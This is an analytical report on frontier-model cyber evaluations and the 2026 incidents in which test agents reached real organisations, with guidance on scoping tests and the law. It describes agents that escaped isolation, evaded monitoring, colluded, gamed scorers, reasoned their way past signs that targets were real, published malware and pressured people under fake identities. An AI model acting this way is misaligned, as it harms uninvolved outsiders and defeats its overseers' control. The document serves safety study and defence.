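Counting alerts won't give a fair estimate of how well an agent can avoid detection if the agent has no reason to try, because it will probably trigger more alerts than it has to. Testers need to tell the agent in the task that alerts carry a penalty, such as ending the run at the first one. But ending runs early would leave the later steps untested, so it makes sense to run the scenario both with and without the penalty.

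Tests can also leave out technical defences. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox and take over the computer.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may reason that its surroundings are simulated. Seah and colleagues noticed signs of this in some outputs from the exercise's other strand, on fraud and data leaks. Such a belief does little to weaken a success as evidence of ability, because a working exploit works whatever the agent believes. It matters much more when a test measures how the agent chooses to behave. An agent that thinks its targets are fake may attack things it would otherwise leave alone, and one that expects graders to be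 watching may behave better than usual.

Astra's clean record with the planted flags could therefore mean that it respected the boundary or that it recognised a trap. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target this test, but warns that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat its work, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI can count only the reasoning that the model writes down. When it instructed Astra to attack a planted flag and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. In AISI's long simulated cyber runs, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing. So if an agent never mentions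 a test, that is weak evidence that it thought the setting was real.

A better method is to run the same task several times with different clues about whether it is real and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Even then, an agent's stated beliefs may not explain its actions, as was the case with Mythos 5 in the replay of AISI's incident.

### Developers' thresholds

Once evaluators trust a score, the developer has to decide what to do about it. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies use thresholds, which are descriptions of ability that trigger further tests, stronger safeguards or limits on release. These were their cyber thresholds in January 2026, in shortened form:

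| Developer | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders fix them, or cause widespread losses through fraud (three separate thresholds) |
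| Microsoft, top level | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or help well-resourced experts devise new attacks on hardened targets |
| OpenAI, top level | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

A "hardened" target is one with strong security measures. Most of the thresholds describe a model that either gives a lot of help to people with little expertise or carries out whole attacks alone.

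None of these definitions includes a test score. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to use their judgement, and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security. It advises against relying on any single evaluation, but says it is still unclear what combination of evidence would be enough. It names some strong indicators, including finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware and attacking hardened targets without help. Developers should judge whether the model does these things significantly better than the other resources available to an attacker.

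There is good reason to leave scores out, because models can reach a fixed score by memorising published answers, and a hard benchmark may become easy within months. But leaving them out also means that outsiders can't predict the decision or easily check it.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI warned in August 2026, based on preliminary tests, that Astra might reach Critical, the top level of its framework. It had rated all its earlier models, including Sol, below that level. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

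According to OpenAI, the evidence included automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

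Using recent flaws makes it less likely that the model learned the answers in training. But an agent with internet access could still look them up, so an evaluator would want to know what the agent could access. The two unreported flaws are more convincing evidence because no answers to them had been published.

In the expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

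OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra meets the threshold. The evidence fits the first of the two conditions best, but doesn't fully match its wording. The condition requires "many" hardened critical systems, while the announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI says in its summary that Astra works without a person guiding each step, which is a weaker claim. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how much the experts contributed. It may have further evidence, but in what it announced, "many" is inferred from a few impressive cases.

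Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra and concluded that it could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but did not see it successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. The two may have tested different systems, allowed different amounts of help or meant different things by "hardened", an ambiguity the Forum had warned about. The outside check was also partial, because Irregular does not say whether Astra meets OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose which evidence to present and made the decision.

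OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, because the designation held back its own product. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the new safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. But OpenAI also had a reason to exaggerate, because "critical" cyber ability is a selling point for customers who want to find flaws in their own software.

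### Whether tests understate or overstate the risk

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might reveal more capability. Broken tasks, refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) would also make a model look weaker than it is. Seeing the answers beforehand or gaming the grader inflates a model's score, and a test network without defenders makes attacks look easier than they would be against a well-guarded company.

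Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate what a model can do from how much harm will follow. A score is more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it, if someone has checked the successes for cheating. But a forecast of harm based on that score is more likely to be too high, because many targets have defenders, public models have filters, and criminals may be slow to adopt the tools. None of these sources measures how large either error is.

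A confirmed success also proves more than a failure. If Astra breaks out of a current browser's sandbox and the testers confirm it, that result holds even if the benchmark is flawed. Its failure to solve any of Irregular's Elite challenges is much weaker evidence, because it might succeed with another attempt or a better set-up. A developer deciding on safeguards should therefore give more weight to a few confirmed successes than to a long list of failures. By that standard, OpenAI was right to restrict Astra, even though its published evidence for "many" systems is thin.

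## How tests reached real systems in 2026

As models get better at attacking, mistakes in the tests get more dangerous. In 2026, agents in several cyber tests attacked organisations and people who were not part of the tests. In tests run with Irregular, the environment was supposed to be offline but had an internet connection. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. At OpenAI, agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them.

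| Test | Intended boundary | What agents reached | Longest time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests for several developers | No internet access | Several companies' systems and data | About seven months |
| AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July | Internet access for tools, attacks only inside the range | The code-sharing site GitHub and people who use it | Three days |
| OpenAI's July test | An isolated environment | Hugging Face's live systems | At most two weeks |

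### Environments that testers believed were offline

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

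All three happened during capture-the-flag challenges that Irregular had built. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but didn't specify where the models could and couldn't look for the flag. But the machines were online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

The July review missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. Anthropic found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

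The worst damage that Anthropic identified in July occurred because the name of a company Irregular had invented for agents to attack happened to match a real company's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later account, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

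Other developers' models attacked the same domain. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into the real site, then found and used credentials for operating it. The model had also been told that it had no internet access. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta disclosed a case in which its model got internet access through a testing error and exploited a vulnerability at another company. The Indian Express also lists Google and China's Moonshot AI among companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

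According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the test simulated a malicious employee using AI to get at a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but the check missed the real domain, which was obscure. The instructions gave agents the practice target's name and the internal addresses where they should find it, but Anthropic's prompt didn't include a rule that everything else was off limits.

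### How the models reacted to signs that a target was real

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of the four. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In a different challenge, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes these all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the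 real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged them.

An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and unrelated to the challenge, and stopped. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

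In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of its three models had stopped by itself, and said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when Anthropic later reran the research model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped by chance.

### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular blames the domain name on "human oversight", meaning a person's mistake. It says that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, and that this issue came from a single scenario. That fits the shared domain name but not the rest of what Anthropic found, because Anthropic's three July incidents happened in three different scenarios, all with an open internet connection.

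Irregular also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site's security was so weak that most frontier models could break in. This is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it doesn't help explain why they attacked a site outside the network they had been given, which is more worrying.

The company says such incidents are hard to spot. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms throughout a hacking test because the agents are supposed to be hacking. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. These conditions make a stray attack hard to find in the logs, but testers can check whether a machine can reach the internet without reading them. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have checked every route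 to the internet before the tests began.

CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some security specialists criticised the companies for not designing their test environments securely, and that Irregular gave few details of its fixes. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reports that critics called Irregular's account "marketing spin". Irregular says there were "a handful" of attacks on the real domain but gives no count, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how bad the problem was. In its post, Irregular also defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test. That may be true, but in these tests the developers had told their models that they had no internet access.

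### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's July exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents could use the internet to download tools. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet.

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
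|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into an open-source project, during which it invented identities to pressure a maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. It also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and material.

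GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public and used it to investigate a system inside the range. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code intended for the range, but the setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. But the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. AISI might have taken longer to notice if the agent hadn't needed Tor to get round restrictions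 on GitHub.

AISI found no real-world harm, which it partly credits to people outside the institute. The maintainer turned down the code, and a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

### Why AISI's agents went out of scope

AISI attributes the out-of-scope behaviour partly to the agents' persistence in looking for ways to reach a hard goal. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. However, in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

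The institute also blames its own choices. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring built to follow the runs live. It hadn't told the agents how to behave on the open internet, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. (Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its operators intend, including by respecting limits.)

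AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on 23 October. In simulated replays, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

According to The Indian Express, the model made invalid arguments that its targets were simulated but no invalid arguments that they were real. A model that was simply confused would probably have made both kinds of mistake. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that a model reasons toward the conclusion it needs in order to continue.

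Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same nine Mythos 5 runs. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the main run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI also found the problem particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but got similar results with other companies' models.

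Replays are limited as evidence because a model's claim that its target is simulated is correct in a replay, however bad its argument. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure. Their advice seems sound for Mythos 5, which made the same claim during the July runs, when it was false. Good behaviour in a replay is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test.

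### Isolation that agents defeated

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then reached Hugging Face's live systems. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents also researched ways to falsify their own records because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had captured the flag. Scientific American reports that when OpenAI deleted the message board, the agents built another by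 a different method. METR took no payment for the review but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. The review covered dates set by OpenAI and left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's investigation, so it is good evidence about the agents' behaviour but not about how well OpenAI handled them.

### Disclosures from September to December

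In October, agents belonging to Trajectory Labs attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs was testing whether the agents would break rules when given an impossible task. This wasn't a test of hacking ability, but it reached an outsider in much the same way. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs told the agents to retrieve official answers to problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this.

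On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the site. Epoch AI noticed and gave them a way to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a bait address that Epoch AI had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents identified it as a copy and reached the original again.

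Epoch AI had not consented to the first round of tests, but it agreed to further tests from 26 October in which agents would have internet access. The agents reached its real site again. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents got no private data. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

In this case, the protections built into the model's public interface were switched on. AISI and Anthropic had both stressed that the usual cyber safeguards were off in their own incidents. Their absence matters when estimating how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, but the October tests suggest that safeguards don't always prevent it.

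Some agent activity on the internet doesn't seem to have come from cyber tests. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from at least 6 March, agents used a public web-scanning service to get around limits on their internet access. The agents tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The paper links at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. The agents appear to have been looking for data, so the counts here exclude these cases.

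In the most recent report, from December, Zorz describes a misconfigured router in AISI's new hardened range. It let models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz mentions no effect on outsiders. The fault made the test easier than AISI had intended, and it shows that a configuration error can get past even an experienced team that is paying close attention to security.

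### Why the rates are not comparable

In July, Anthropic reported 6 affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI reported 10 out of 122, or about 8 per cent. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but its tests were not necessarily that much more dangerous.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any action outside the test's scope. The most serious attempts AISI counted all failed, so its count would be much lower, and perhaps zero, by Anthropic's standard.

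AISI and Anthropic also used different denominators. AISI's 122 runs all came from one difficult exercise with open internet access, and Mythos 5 accounted for more than a third of them. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, most of which gave the model no reason to attack an outsider. A better denominator for the domain-name incident would be the number of times Opus 4.7 attempted that scenario. If it made 400 attempts (an invented figure), the four attacks would give a rate of 1 in 100. The choice of total can be arbitrary. Measured against the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, seven runs is about 1 in 69 million, although the incidents are just as serious.

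Comparing models within AISI's exercise is more informative, provided that the faulty prompts didn't fall mainly on one model's runs. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. If the two models were equally likely to go out of scope and every run were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent. The other five models never went out of scope in 44 runs between them, but even if those runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true out-of-scope rate of up to about 8 per cent.

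### Operational failure or model behaviour

Anthropic at first interpreted its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. The models had been told that they were offline and should capture a flag, so on this view it was understandable that they took whatever they found to be part of the exercise.

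Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view of the incidents in general. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that people have lumped together quite different failures, though all involved a lack of monitoring.

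By September, Anthropic had changed its view of its models' behaviour. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now sees two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning about whether a target is real, and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish a task.

Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the PyPI run separately, and they attributed 79 per cent of it to real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to upload the package, the model answered yes about 88 per cent of the time. That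 figure was near zero by the time it published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had only grown.

In another replay, Anthropic added signs that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of cases, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message told it outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of cases.

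These results also cast doubt on Anthropic's view in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly set out which systems were in scope. In the later experiments, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. The real run lasted more than 1,800 actions. AISI's prompt did list the networks in scope, but that wasn't enough.

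Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. He argues that similar behaviour across several developers' models suggests the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training. He points out that developers have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to get rid of it and haven't managed to.

Anthropic's change of mind is more credible because it went against the company's interest. A bad network setting is less embarrassing for a company that sells models than a flaw in the models. Anthropic also asked METR to investigate independently and published the PyPI transcript so others could check its analysis.

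The two readings mostly explain different things. Operators' mistakes explain how the agents in Irregular's tests could reach outsiders, and a properly isolated network would have prevented every one of those incidents, regardless of how the models behaved. But an open connection doesn't explain why Mythos 5 went out of scope so much more often than the other models in AISI's exercise, or why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real. The operational reading is weakest for OpenAI's July test, where the agents broke through an existing barrier, though better monitoring might have caught them sooner.

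Counting on newer models to behave better would be risky for testers. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. But AISI found the opposite trend in OpenAI's models. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on the software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models did.

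## Authorising a test and fixing its scope

Testers can't count on a model to stay within the limits of a test, so people have to agree on those limits before the first run. Security firms have done this for decades, because clients pay them to attack live systems. Most of their practice carries over to AI agents, but parts of it depend on the tester being a person who can call someone with questions.

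### What security testers agree in advance

The US standards institute NIST described the usual practice in its 2008 guide to security testing, SP 800-115. Before testing starts, the testers and the organisation write an assessment plan covering the scope, who may test, the logistics, the handling of sensitive data and the response to incidents. A test that involves real break-ins may also need rules of engagement, which permit the testers to carry out attacks that the organisation's policies normally forbid.

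The plan lists the addresses that testers may attack and, separately, those they must leave alone, such as a critical payroll database. Permission has to come from whoever controls each system, who isn't always the client. If part of the client's network sits on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too. NIST warns testers who scan for wireless devices that a device within range may belong to a neighbour or a visitor. An AI agent with open internet access can reach far more computers that belong to outsiders.

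NIST wants the plan to state forbidden activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". The plan should also define what counts as an incident, name a main and an alternate contact on each side, and specify who may restart a halted test. Testers who want to depart from the plan need permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it.

The plan also covers how testers store, send and delete the data they collect, some of which may belong to people outside the organisation. If a test might expose personal data, NIST suggests using a separate system filled with fake records. A cyber range is already such a system, so if real personal data appears in one, it is a sign that the agent has left the range.

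### How European banks run their tests

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires many large financial firms to let testers attack their live systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU, a testing framework from the European Central Bank (ECB). According to an ECB supervisory guide (2025), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding.

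| Role | Job in a bank test | Nearest equivalent in an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | Manages the test for the bank and can halt it | Staff who watch the runs and can end them |
| Threat intelligence provider | Studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios | Scenario designers |
| Red team | Attacks | The agent and the staff who instruct it |
| Blue team | Defends, without knowing about the test | Often missing |
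| Test managers | Oversee the test for the public authority | No fixed equivalent |

The authority first notifies the bank that it must run a test. Within three months, the bank sends a project plan, contact details and a code name for the test. Within six months of the notification, it submits a scope document, which the bank's management body and the authority must both approve. The threat intelligence provider then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The red team writes a test plan, which the bank and the authority must also approve. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress reports. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review it together, and the bank plans how to fix the weaknesses it revealed.

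Testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data or systems, deliberately interrupt critical functions, add systems to the scope without approval or leak the results. The ECB's framework (2025) also bans blackmail, threats and bribery. The test plan must list permitted and forbidden techniques, including the ethical limits on social engineering, which AISI's instructions to its agents in July 2026 lacked.

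Under TIBER-EU, the control team can halt a test at any time if it causes or could cause damage. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends that the team's head have a back-up at all times. It also says the head should pause the test when, for example, the defenders shut down critical servers or report the "attack" to the police.

The banks' rules also let the control team give stuck testers a "leg-up", meaning information or access that gets them to the next stage. The test plan describes the possible leg-ups in advance. Agent tests could likewise include planned hints, which would give a stuck agent a legitimate way to continue.

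The bank rules mainly protect the bank, although the control team must also assess risks to third parties. In an agent test, damage to the practice network matters little and outsiders are most at risk, so the line between permitted and forbidden systems is even more important than in a bank test.

### What changes when the tester is an agent

DORA's rules rely heavily on the testers' experience and reputation, and a newly trained model has no record of either. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

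A human tester who is unsure about the scope can ask, and NIST expects the testers and the client's contact to meet when such questions arise. An AI agent may instead pick an interpretation without asking. Claude acted on "the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope", according to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in The Record. Agents therefore need an explicit rule that being able to reach a system doesn't mean they may attack it, and a way to ask for help or end the run.

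Repetition makes rare mistakes likely. If each run independently has a 1 per cent chance of going out of scope, the chance that at least one of 50 runs does so is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the rate per run has to be about 0.1 per cent or less. To be 95 per cent confident of this, testers would need about 3,000 pilot runs without a single violation, far more runs than in the test itself. Real runs also aren't independent, because they share the same instructions, so one ambiguous sentence could make many of them go wrong in the same way. Pilot runs are therefore useful for finding bad instructions, but they can't show that good instructions are enough to prevent violations.

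### Making the document, the instructions and the network agree

The scope of an agent test is defined in three places: the document people sign, the instructions the agent receives, and the network settings that determine what it can reach. The agent usually doesn't see the signed document, so any limit that appears only there doesn't affect what it does.

In several of the 2026 incidents, the agents' instructions didn't match the access they actually had. Irregular's instructions said the network was offline when it was online, and AISI's agents could reach far more than the networks they were told to attack.

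A smaller mismatch is enough to spoil a test. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes an evaluation of Kimi K3 by the testing firm Frontier Security. The firm blocked most of the web but allowed some sites needed to maintain the agent's software packages. GitHub was still reachable, and the model copied the benchmark answers from it.

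An agent that can't complete its task on the machines it is allowed to use may try to reach others. Testers should therefore confirm that the task is possible within the scope, as well as that the agent can't get outside it.

A sensible approach is to write the list of permitted addresses once and copy it into the document, the prompt and the network rules. Before the first run, someone should try to reach each permitted address and a sample of forbidden ones from the machine the agent will use.

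### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

Scenarios need invented companies, websites and staff, but an agent that looks for them on the real internet may find a real company or person with the same name. The safest domain names are those reserved by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, because no outside company can register them. They include every name ending in ".test", ".example" or ".invalid", as well as example.com, example.net and example.org.

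Three blocks of internet addresses are reserved for use in documents: 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255, and 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. They suit files and emails that mention an outside address. Testers normally give the machines in a range private addresses, such as those beginning with 10, which public networks don't carry. But any organisation may use the same addresses internally, so if the range has a faulty connection to the tester's office network, the agent may find a real office computer at an address it was told to attack.

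Reserved names make a scenario less realistic, because an agent that sees ".test" can tell it is in a test. A tester who needs a convincing name can register an ordinary domain. If the agent strays onto the internet, it will then reach the tester's own server. The tester has to keep the registration for as long as anyone uses the scenario, or a stranger could buy the name.

If a test mentions software that doesn't exist, testers should either register its name themselves or make sure that the agent can't reach the public registry, because checking that the name is free isn't always enough. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, the invented company's setup instructions mentioned Python software that didn't exist, and Mythos 5 used that name for its package. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the model tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account, then found a free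 email provider instead.

For any name that isn't reserved, testers can look up the domain's registration, search the web for the company name and similar spellings, and check company registers, package registries and code-sharing sites. They should repeat the search shortly before the test, since anyone can register a name in minutes. Irregular's check missed an obscure domain, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove a name is unused.

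### Authorisation and intent in US and UK law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. The court left open whether a written limit is enough to put something off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed. This is another reason to enforce a test's scope with network controls as well as setting it out in the authorisation document.

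Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence if they make a computer do something with the intention of getting access to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and they know that it is. The intention doesn't have to concern any particular computer. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control access, so a weak password doesn't count as consent.

An agent's unintended intrusion is a hard case because both laws depend on a person's state of mind. The agent isn't a legal person, and its stated beliefs aren't automatically its operator's. The operator meant to attack only its own machines. If the staff honestly thought the network was sealed, they didn't know that the agent would get unauthorised access to a stranger's computer, so the basic UK offence doesn't seem to apply. A US prosecutor would also struggle to show that the staff accessed that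 computer intentionally. Carelessness about isolation is not enough for either basic offence, though it might support a civil claim for negligence.

The position changes if the staff notice that the agent has broken into a stranger's system and let it carry on, because they now know what it is doing. Not watching may not protect them, since courts in both countries can treat a deliberate refusal to look as knowledge. It is less clear how courts would treat an operator who knows that similar agents have gone outside their permitted scope before and runs the test anyway. Knowing the general risk is not the same as knowing that this run will break into someone's computer, but it makes a claim of surprise harder to believe.

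Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who look for flaws to get them fixed and try to avoid harm. It may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into an uninvolved company during a test of the agent's abilities. The policy is also not a defence in court.

The Record says the 2026 incidents could lead to criminal liability under computer misuse laws, and that extracting live data creates legal risks for the victim as well as for Anthropic. ComplexDiscovery concludes that isolation, restricted access and monitoring are recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard of care. It says liability would depend on the facts, the applicable law and the contracts between the companies, which are not public. Anthropic says its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises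 they had been given. That may help show what the company intended, but it isn't a substitute for the victims' consent.

Lowenstein Sandler reports that the victim of OpenAI's July incident had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* says AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its own incident. But neither ComplexDiscovery nor Lowenstein Sandler mentions a prosecution or court ruling over the incidents, so there is still no authoritative answer on how these laws apply to an agent that goes beyond its authorised scope.

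### Dividing responsibility between developer and evaluator

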